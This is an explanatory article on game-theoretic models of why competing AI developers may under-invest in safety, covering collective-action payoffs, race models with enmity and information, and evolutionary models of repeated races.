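# Why competing AI developers may under-invest in safety

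## The collective-action problem in AI development

A collective-action problem arises when every member of a group would gain if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. Overfishing and air pollution are standard cases. Companies building the most capable AI models may face such a problem over safety, because careful development takes time and money, and a company that spends less on it may overtake its rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They left open whether a race would produce the problem and how severe it would be. The answers depend largely on the size of the reward for being first and on who bears the losses when something goes wrong.

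### The competitors and what safety costs them

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Few organizations can afford to be one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) lists five American developers as the leaders in computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division. OpenAI alone had committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

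AI companies compete for revenue and for a small pool of skilled researchers. Askell et al. list the usual advantages of entering a market first: a company can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and claim scarce hardware, data and talent. They also acknowledge that latecomers often do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In those cases, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Competition for staff can also favor caution. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted engineers.

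The United States and China are competing for strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the view that whoever first controls AI as capable as the best humans in every field would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In 2024, a US congressional commission advised Congress to set up a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop such AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this advice and doubt that one state could turn a lead in AI into domination, but believing that it could is enough to make a government hurry.

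Safety investment is whatever a developer gives up in speed, money, computing power or staff to make disaster less likely. The trade-off is clearest with computing power, which can serve customers, train stronger models or run safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the three shares as i + x + s = 1, so any increase in the safety share s must come out of the other two. Staff time involves the same trade-off. In November 2026, Anthropic put off its next training run by six weeks and used the time to move technical employees onto safety, security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend), as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

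Testing a finished model and holding it back reduce its time on the market. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. A chief executive has an interest in describing a delay as a sacrifice, but Anthropic gave investors a similar account in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, quotes the prospectus's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

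### A private cost and a shared benefit

Game theory is the mathematics of choices that affect one another. It uses a number, called the payoff, to represent how good an outcome is for a player. The payoff can stand for profit or anything else the player cares about. An externality is a cost or benefit of a player's choice that falls on others, so the player doesn't take it into account.

Suppose three developers would all suffer from an AI disaster, and each can adopt a safety measure that costs it 3 and reduces the group's expected losses by 6, or 2 per developer. Each developer would spend 3 to save itself 2, so all three decline and gain nothing. If all three had adopted the measure, each would have spent 3 and saved 6, 2 from each developer's measure, for a net gain of 3.

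Goodwill alone does not get all three developers to pay. If two pay and the third does not, the third gains 4 while the other two net 1 each. A developer is better off by 1 if it does not pay, whatever the others do, so not paying is a dominant strategy. The outcome in which nobody pays is a Nash equilibrium, because no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone.

The result depends on the number of developers. A single developer would keep the whole benefit of 6, so it would spend the 3. With two developers, each would get back exactly what it spent, and with three or more, each would get back less, so none would spend anything. The example includes no prize for finishing first, so shared losses alone are enough to cause the shortfall. Competition for commercial leadership adds to it.

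Losses to the public widen the gap. If the same measure also spares people outside the industry an expected loss of 12, the total benefit rises to 18, at a cost of 3. The developer deciding whether to pay still counts only its own benefit of 2.

### Two yardsticks for under-investment

"Too little safety" can therefore mean less than the developers would choose jointly if they could bind one another and wanted the best total result for themselves, or less than society would choose, counting everyone's losses and benefits. Suppose a measure costs c, cuts the combined losses of N developers by L, and cuts the public's losses by E. One developer acting for itself pays if its share of the benefit, L/N, is greater than c. The developers as a group would agree to pay if L is greater than c. Society gains if L + E is greater than c. With N = 3, L = 6 and E = 12, a measure costing 3 fails only because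 the developers do not act together. A measure costing 10 would fail even if they did, because their joint benefit is only 6, although society would gain a net 8.

Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom that leaves safety below both the social optimum and the level the companies themselves would prefer. Most formal models use only the companies' joint interest as their standard. Gan's benchmark is the research speed that maximizes the developers' joint payoff, which Gan distinguishes from a social optimum because it leaves out customers' gains and outsiders' losses. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise assume that a disaster costs firms only their future profits, and they remark that firms would find restraint easier if they also took social losses into account. Proving that developers would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly therefore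 does not prove that this pace is slow enough for everyone else.

Solving a collective-action problem among companies can harm the public. A price war is such a problem for the companies in it, but it benefits their customers, which is why antitrust law forbids companies to end it by agreement. Similarly, if AI brings cures and cheaper services, customers lose something by waiting, and companies that agreed to slow down might be protecting their profits as much as the public.

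Companies in other industries where speed is profitable, such as pharmaceuticals, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers' caution make companies bear the cost of their own failures. They expect each of these to work less well for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and often its developer cannot either. The victims may be third parties or people not yet born. A large enough disaster would also exceed what a company or its insurer could pay, so even under strict liability the company would not take the whole loss into account.

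### Three games and their predictions

A race may have a different structure from the cost-sharing example. Three small games show the difference. In each, developers A and B choose either to be careful or to race, which means developing as fast as they can regardless of the state of safety work. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a lone racer wins a large prize and its careful rival gets nothing:

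| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model, two AI developers, A and B, each choose between racing and being careful. If B is careful, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. B faces the same payoffs, so each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

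In a stag hunt, the name of which comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, the best outcome for everyone is joint care:

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer now does best to be careful if its rival is careful (a payoff of 4 against 3) and to race if its rival races (2 against 0). Both being careful and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose A believes that B will be careful with probability p. A's expected payoff is 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so being careful is better when p exceeds 2/3. A developer that would much prefer both to be careful may still race because it doubts that its rival will be careful.

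Chicken takes its name from drivers who steer at each other to see who swerves. It describes a race in which a collision is the worst result for both:

| Chicken | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In this game, A wants to do the opposite of B. If neither developer chooses at random, there are two stable outcomes. In each, one developer races and the other is careful, and both would prefer to be the one racing. There is also an equilibrium in which each developer chooses at random and is careful with probability 1/3, so both race 4/9 of the time. A should be careful only if it thinks B's chance of being careful is below 1/3, so a developer known for restraint gives its rival a reason to race.

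The remedy depends on which payoff table applies. Promises do not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because A gains by racing even when it is sure B will keep its word, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2.5 for racing would be enough. It would lower a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2.5, less than the 3 it gets by being careful, and each joint racer's payoff from 1 to −1.5. A penalty of 1.5 would be too small and would turn the dilemma into a game of chicken. The stag hunt needs no penalty. Assurance may be enough, for instance if a developer is open about its plans and this raises its rival's confidence that it will be careful above two thirds. As Askell and colleagues point out, every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. In chicken, assurance alone makes matters worse, and the developers need either a penalty or a settled rule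 about who goes first.

Nobody has measured the payoffs of the actual race, and small changes in the assumptions produce a different game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs they attribute to advocates of racing, a prisoner's dilemma with 3 each for joint restraint, 2 each for joint racing, 4 for a lone racer and 0 for its rival. They then lower joint racing to 1, because of catastrophic risk, and lone racing to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, since racing alone is now no better than joint restraint. However, the two choices only tie at 3 against a careful rival, while racing still wins by 1 to 0 against a racing rival, so the slightest doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that a country which holds back makes its opponent less likely to race.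 They also allow that human extinction may be worse than domination by an adversary. On that view, joint racing falls below 0, and a player facing a determined racer does better to give way, as in the game of chicken.

Developers may also have no dilemma among themselves. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 per round when both are unsafe and only 1 when both are safe, a structure called deadlock. Unsafe play is dominant, and both players prefer the result to joint safety, though the public might not. However, the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety becomes the better outcome once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent. Two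 developers who disagree about that chance may sincerely believe they are playing different games, and the less worried one will see no reason to cooperate.

### Where the models come from

These models build on the theory of arms races and the economics of patent races. Cold War scholars used the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken to study when rival states would hold back. In the patent-race literature, Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) related the number of competing firms to how much each spends on research and how soon a discovery arrives. Fudenberg and Koh observe that research in those models does not create a shared risk of disaster. A firm that loses a patent race loses the money it spent, whereas the winner's mistake in an AI race could harm the winner, the loser and bystanders. A 2013 model from Oxford added that danger by letting each team trade safety for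 a better chance of finishing first.

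## Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the Oxford model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. It began as a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and several later models of AI races extend it.

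### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

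A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. At µ = 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice as much as dropping all precautions. At µ = 0.1, skill hardly matters, and the least careful team will usually win.

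Enmity (e) measures how much a company gains by winning rather than losing to a safe rival, as a share of the gap between its best and worst outcomes, so it does not require hostility. If a company values winning at 10, losing to a safe rival at 0 and a disaster at −90, it gains 10 by winning out of a total range of 100, so e = 0.1. Enmity is higher for a company that cares more about being first or fears disaster less, and lower for one that expects latecomers to do well.

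### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organizations knew how much money and staff they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

All the teams choose the same safety level s because nothing distinguishes them. A team might consider lowering its s by a small amount ε.

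The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, because the AI works with probability s. Losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the team gains ε × se/µ from its better chance of winning.

The team also has a 1/n chance of winning without the change. In that case, the change only makes its AI more dangerous by ε, an expected loss of ε × 1/n.

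The team will therefore go on cutting safety as long as se/µ is greater than 1/n. The two are equal at

s = µ/(en),

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

When µ = 2 and e = 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of s = 2/2 = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, each chooses s = 2/5, and the risk rises to 0.6. Each team now expects to win only one time in five, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own recklessness, but it gains as much as before from a higher score.

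### When each team knows only its own capability

Suppose now that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting safety mostly puts that win at risk. A weak team risks less by cutting safety because it will probably lose.

With two teams, a team of capability x wins with probability x/µ, so cutting safety by ε costs it ε × x/µ. The gain depends on how many rivals the extra ε of score overtakes. Stronger teams are also more careful, which squeezes the scores together. If safety rises with capability at a rate s′, scores rise only at the rate 1 − s′, and an extra ε overtakes rivals across a band of capabilities of width ε/(1 − s′). The gain is then ε × se/[µ(1 − s′)]. Setting gain equal to cost gives se = x(1 − s′), which the straight line s = x/(1 + e) satisfies. For n teams the same steps lead to

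s = x/[1 + e(n − 1)],

again with a maximum of 1.

At e = 1, a team in a race of two chooses s = x/2, and a team in a race of five chooses s = x/5. The most capable team wins, and the best of n random draws between 0 and µ averages nµ/(n + 1). As long as µ is no greater than 1 + e(n − 1), the risk of disaster is therefore

1 − nµ/{(n + 1)[1 + e(n − 1)]}.

With µ = 2 and two teams, the winner's average capability is 4/3, its average safety is 2/3, and the risk is 1/3. With five teams, the winner's average capability rises to 5/3, but it chooses a safety level of only a fifth of its capability, so the risk rises to 2/3. For µ above 1 + e(n − 1), the strongest teams are completely safe and the risk is [1 + e(n − 1)]ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ].

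### When everyone's capability is public

If every team knows where all the others stand, what matters is the leader's margin over the runner-up, written Δ. The runner-up can still win by cutting its safety to just below the leader's safety minus Δ. Write S for the leader's safety. Winning this way is worth about S − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)S. The runner-up gives up when the two are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of

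S = Δ/e,

up to the maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, however capable it is. At e = 0.5 it chooses 0.6.

Two random teams are µ/3 apart on average, and with n teams the average margin between the top two is µ/(n + 1). For µ = 2 and e = 1, that is 2/3 with two teams and 1/3 with five. Average safety is slightly lower than these figures, because a margin above 1 cannot make the leader any safer than completely safe. The full formula for the risk, when µ is at least e, is

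1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ],

which gives 5/12 for two teams and 0.672 for five. For µ below e, the last term drops out.

The table gives the risk of disaster at µ = 2, with the same formulas worked for half the enmity as well.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.672 |
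| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.452 |

In every one of these races, the most capable team wins, and the teams finish in the same order as they would have if all of them had been completely safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the model to study a promise to share the winner's profits, gives a team's expected payoff as average safety × [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]. For two teams with public capabilities and e = 1, average safety is 7/12, so each team's expected payoff is 7/12 × 1/2, or about 0.29. With complete safety, it would have been 0.5.

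That comparison holds before the teams learn who is ahead. Once they know, a trailing team with e = 1 has nothing to gain from an agreement. It expects 0 whether or not the leader is careful, because a rival winning safely is as bad for it as a disaster. At e = 0.5, the trailing team can gain from an agreement. If it is behind by 0.3, it expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from the race and would get 0.5 from an agreement on complete safety.

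When e = 1, a losing team gets 0 whether or not the winner causes a disaster, so a disaster does the losers no further harm. All of the under-investment in safety therefore comes from the competition to win. At lower values of e, a disaster also harms the losers, and the winner ignores that harm, which is a second cause of under-investment.

### Skill, enmity and the number of teams

A higher µ lowers the risk in all three cases, because cutting safety is less likely to change who wins. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines µ, and that the best available response was to steer research toward approaches where cutting safety gives little advantage.

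Lower enmity also reduces the risk. In the table, halving e cuts the risk for two teams with public capabilities from 0.417 to 0.229. The authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Adding more teams usually increases the risk. When capabilities are public, the top two teams are likely to be closer together. When teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, each is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. More teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams are then reckless, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8. At µ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

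This is a weak argument for more competitors. Extra teams start to reduce the risk only once the risk with two teams has fallen to about 5 percent, so they help only in races that are already fairly safe. The paper recommends merging teams in most situations, and adds that splitting one up would require some way to make the new teams forget each other's capabilities.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

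The most surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice" is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. They then all choose the same moderate level of safety. When teams learn only their own capabilities, the weak ones cut back on safety, and sometimes a weak one wins. When they also learn each other's, close rivals cut back on safety, however capable they are.

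The values of µ and e determine whether the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or when they know everyone's. Public information is worse when skill matters a great deal. Under private information, a reckless team can win only if all the teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks as 1/µⁿ. Under public information, the risk arises when the top two teams are close, and the chance of that shrinks only as 1/µ. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 10, the formulas give a risk of 1.3 percent when each knows only its own capability, and 9.7 percent when both capabilities are public.

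At low enmity the order can reverse. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 0.1, the risk is about 10 percent under private information and 5 percent under public information. Even teams that hardly mind losing can be reckless, because weak teams' scores then lie very close together, and a weak team that became a little more careful would lose to teams that are weaker still and even less safe. If capabilities are public, a clear leader doesn't face this risk.

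Developers today are probably closer to the public case than AI researchers were in 2013, because they can test one another's released models, though they know less about unreleased ones. The leading American companies are also only a few months apart, and in this model public information does the most harm when competitors are close. This applies to knowledge of how capable a rival is, whereas knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise can give each side a reason to keep its own.

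### When luck helps decide the winner

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this for a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The authors call m the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, both developers are equally likely to win. A developer with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time at m = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

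Luck matters most for equal rivals who know they are equal. Under this formula, a state that cuts safety by ε raises its chance of winning by about εm/4, from one half. The gain is ε × se × m/4 and the loss is ε × 1/2. These balance at s = 2/(em), so both states choose that level of safety, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, they are completely safe at m = 2 and choose s = 0.2 at m = 10. In the 2013 model, two equal rivals with public capabilities take no precautions.

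Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that when states know no one's capability, or only their own, risk rises with m wherever risk is above zero. When capabilities are public, they proved only that risk is higher when m is very large than when it is near zero. Risk is still no higher when states know no one's capability than when each knows only its own.

However, the warning about public information does not always hold. In their simulation with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. The difference can be small even at the decisive end, where the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 0.495 for both public and private information at the same µ and e.

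So it matters how decisive the race to build advanced AI is, and nobody has measured that. The paper predicts that m will be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. The AI race would seem to be fairly decisive if developers train each new model as a larger or better version of the last, and less decisive if success depends on an undiscovered method.

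Their historical evidence is suggestive at best. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb could work, and the United States then spent heavily and held the Trinity test despite Edward Teller's early fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The authors read this as a race that became more dangerous as it became more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which raised the stakes regardless of the physics, and the project's scientists had calculated that ignition was improbable.

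The missile race of the 1950s shows how private information can speed up a race by leading a state to think, wrongly, that it is behind. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and in 1957 the US Air Force privately expected them to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is weaker evidence about safety, because it is a count of missiles, not of skipped precautions.

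The model also allows states to differ in how much they mind a disaster. If one state minds less, it takes more risk, and its rival then cuts safety as well. The authors suggest that democracies may be the more cautious side, by analogy with evidence that they try harder to limit casualties in war. A cautious state takes more risk against a less cautious rival than it would against an equally cautious one.

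### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety matters, because a team that comes second never switches on a dangerous AI. In practice, rivals a few months behind will probably finish their own AI systems, and developers also run risks while they are still testing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety be a weighted average, with a weight of γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. At γ = 1 only the winner matters, and at γ = 0.5 both count equally. When neither state knows its capability, the safety that each chooses is multiplied by

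γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e),

subject as before to the maximum of 1.

This makes a large difference to the safest result in the table. In the original model, two teams with no information, µ = 2 and e = 1 choose complete safety, and there is no risk of disaster. With γ = 0.5, the multiplier is one half, each state chooses s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. A state's precautions now partly protect its rival's victory, which is worth nothing to that state when e = 1. This adds the cost-sharing problem of the previous section to the contest to be first.

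Simulations with public capabilities showed the same direction of change. In those races, the loser's carelessness now affects the risk too, and the loser tends to be weaker and less careful than the winner. Gan goes further and assumes that a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake. If several developers will reach dangerous levels of capability, as seems likely when they are so close together, the 2013 model probably understates the risk.

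### When safety costs less speed

A team's score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers it by one. If each unit lowered the score by k instead, the no-information result would become s = µ/(ekn). For five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises s from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the risk from 0.6 to 0.2. If safety did not slow teams down at all, none would have a reason to skimp on it.

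*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where developers divide their spending between safety and performance. When safety reduces performance only slightly, developers stay safe even if their capabilities are close. When it reduces performance a lot, which the paper considers more likely, subsidies that help a laggard catch up lead both developers to cut corners on safety.

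Some safety work helps performance. A company may learn more about its models by making them safer, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability. A developer can also give up money instead of time by taking the computing power for safety research from its customers, which lets its capability research continue at the same pace. In Gan's illustrative scenario, doing this early enough cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent and means giving up about two months' worth of customer services.

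That scenario has a single, regulated developer. A competing developer that served fewer customers would lose revenue and might then afford less computing power for its next model. The choice between speed and safety would therefore return later, in a weaker form.

Making safety easier to achieve may also reduce risk by less than the formula above suggests. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough. Developers can respond to better protection by going faster, as drivers may with better brakes. The 2013 model leaves this out because danger in that model depends only on s, so extra capability is never dangerous in itself.

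A larger lead may not always reduce risk. In the 2013 model, a bigger gap makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that may deploy a technology before they know how to control its risks, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize that line of work as showing that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

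### Splitting an industry's resources

In the 2013 model, a new team brings its own capability and takes nothing from existing teams. But computing power and skilled researchers are limited, so a new company may have to take them from existing ones. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied what happens when more firms share a fixed total of resources. Each firm divides its share between safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down, and speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people).

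As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. The industry therefore moves faster and spends less on safety, although its total resources are the same. This raises the chance of disaster if a firm reaches general intelligence. The effect of the number of competitors is clearer here than in the 2013 model, because only the division of resources changes.

This model also allows for the possibility that everyone might be better off if nobody built the AI, which the earlier model's assumptions rule out. A firm can expect to gain from reaching general intelligence only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of reaching it is negative, but firms still race.

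An example with made-up numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner of a race gains 1 if there is no disaster, every firm loses 10 if there is one, and the chance of disaster is 15 percent whoever wins. On average, the winner gets 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65, and a firm whose rival wins gets −0.15 × 10 = −1.5. Each firm would get 0 if nobody built the AI, but if somebody is going to build it anyway, a firm is better off by 0.85 if it wins.

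Dziuda makes the same point in UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago policy school's account of the research. Firms that stay out of the market suffer from a disaster too, so they may as well take part and hope to win. The researchers think this helps explain why some company leaders warn about advanced AI and ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars in the technology. This is possible, but the same behavior would fit a leader who thinks the risk is small or who expects regulation to hurt competitors more.

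The critical number of firms also affects whether governments should limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings general intelligence sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the chance of disaster, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. Above the critical number, it raises that chance. A limit on computing power could therefore make disaster more likely in an industry with few firms and less likely in one with many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can sometimes improve welfare, as can a cautious public project that competes with private firms. They do not recommend a single policy for every market, and their model cannot be used to determine whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

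One argument is that, contrary to what the game of chicken would suggest, if a company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down as well. In Gan's model of competing developers, however, rivals may respond by slowing down or speeding up, depending on how large the prize is compared with the value of the companies' existing business.

### One prize and one decision

All the models so far assume that the race has a single finish. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, one commenter objected that companies compete throughout, because having the best AI at each stage is valuable. A developer whose system comes second can still earn money from it and try again with the next one. This makes losing any one round less harmful, which means a lower e in the model. A company with paying customers also has something to lose from a smaller failure, which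 gives it a reason for care that is missing when the only possible failure is a disaster. But frequent releases bring frequent deadlines, and developers may cut testing short to meet them.

The teams also choose their safety level once and keep it. Another commenter thought this unrealistic, since a company's leaders might invest far more in safety once they believed their current work was dangerous. The commenter particularly doubted that teams would become more dangerous by learning about their own capability. Anthropic's postponement of a training run in November 2026 is an example of a developer changing its safety level during a race.

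A company that can raise its safety level later can also lower it when a rival gets close. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach their equilibrium in practice through a series of small reductions, as one team lowers its safety a little and the others respond. If each company can see what the others did last time, it can also make its safety level depend on theirs, which no team can do in a race with only one decision.

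## Races over many rounds, in theory and in experiments

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers choose how careful to be in every round and earn money before anyone reaches the finish. Other researchers have since studied this race on networks, paid people to play it as a game, and had language models play it.

### The rules of the repeated race

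Two developers race through W rounds of work. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed s, so a developer that is always unsafe finishes in W/s rounds. Each round also brings in a benefit b from products sold along the way, which the two developers divide in proportion to their speeds:

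| One developer's payoff per round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Developer plays unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, which is 1.4 more per round in both cases.

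The first developer to finish also takes a large prize B, and developers that finish together split it. Unsafe play has only two drawbacks. Customers may find out and refuse the product, and a setback may wipe out everything the developer has earned. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that is always unsafe and p/2 for one that is unsafe half the time. A safe developer has no risk of a setback, even if its rival is unsafe.

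### Copying what pays

Han and his co-authors do not assume that developers work out their best strategy. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who do better. In their calculations, 100 developers meet one another in pairs. From time to time, a developer with average payoff f₁ compares itself with another whose payoff is f₂, and copies that developer's strategy with probability

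1/{1 + exp[−β(f₂ − f₁)]}.

If β is zero, the choice is a coin toss. If β is large, the developer almost always copies a more successful one and almost never a less successful one. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random, which lets new strategies enter the population. The result is a forecast of the share of time each strategy prevails.

The developers have three strategies. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's choice from the previous round. Game theorists call this last strategy tit for tat.

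In a large population with only two strategies, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more against an opponent equally likely to use either.

### Where unsafe play spreads although safety pays better

If the prize is large enough, the payoffs from each round hardly matter. In one of the paper's examples, the prize B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with a benefit b of 4.

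Two safe developers share the prize after W rounds and so average B/(2W) per round each. Two unsafe developers share it after only W/s rounds, which raises the average to sB/(2W), but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for the pair when 1 is greater than (1 − p)s, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize, while the unsafe one averages (1 − p)sB/W. Adding up what each strategy earns against both kinds of opponent gives B/(2W) for safety and (1 − p) × 3sB/(2W) for unsafe play. Safety comes out ahead only when

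p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between these thresholds, developers would all earn more if they all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

At p = 0.6, for example, two safe developers each average 0.5 in units of B/W, and two unsafe ones each average 0.3. A lone unsafe developer gets 0.6 and its safe rival gets nothing. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Once p passes 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67, a developer facing a safe rival does better by being safe too, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Unsafe play still spreads until p reaches 0.78, because a safe developer gets nothing when it meets an unsafe one.

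Conditional safety does not change these thresholds. A developer that starts safe against an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round. Matching the rival's speed afterwards never closes the gap, so the developer loses the prize just as surely as one that stays safe throughout.

More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With N developers, the lower threshold stays where it was and the upper one becomes

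1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For s = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer.

### When a safety rule is needless or harmful

Above the upper threshold, the risk of a setback is high enough that most developers choose safety voluntarily, so requiring it changes little. Below the lower threshold, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones (1.35 times as much at p = 0.1 and s = 1.5). Han and colleagues call this region the innovation zone and warn that enforcing safety there would reduce welfare. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) repeats the warning for penalties on all unsafe play, while *Mediating Artificial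 Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) tests both fines and rewards in the same game.

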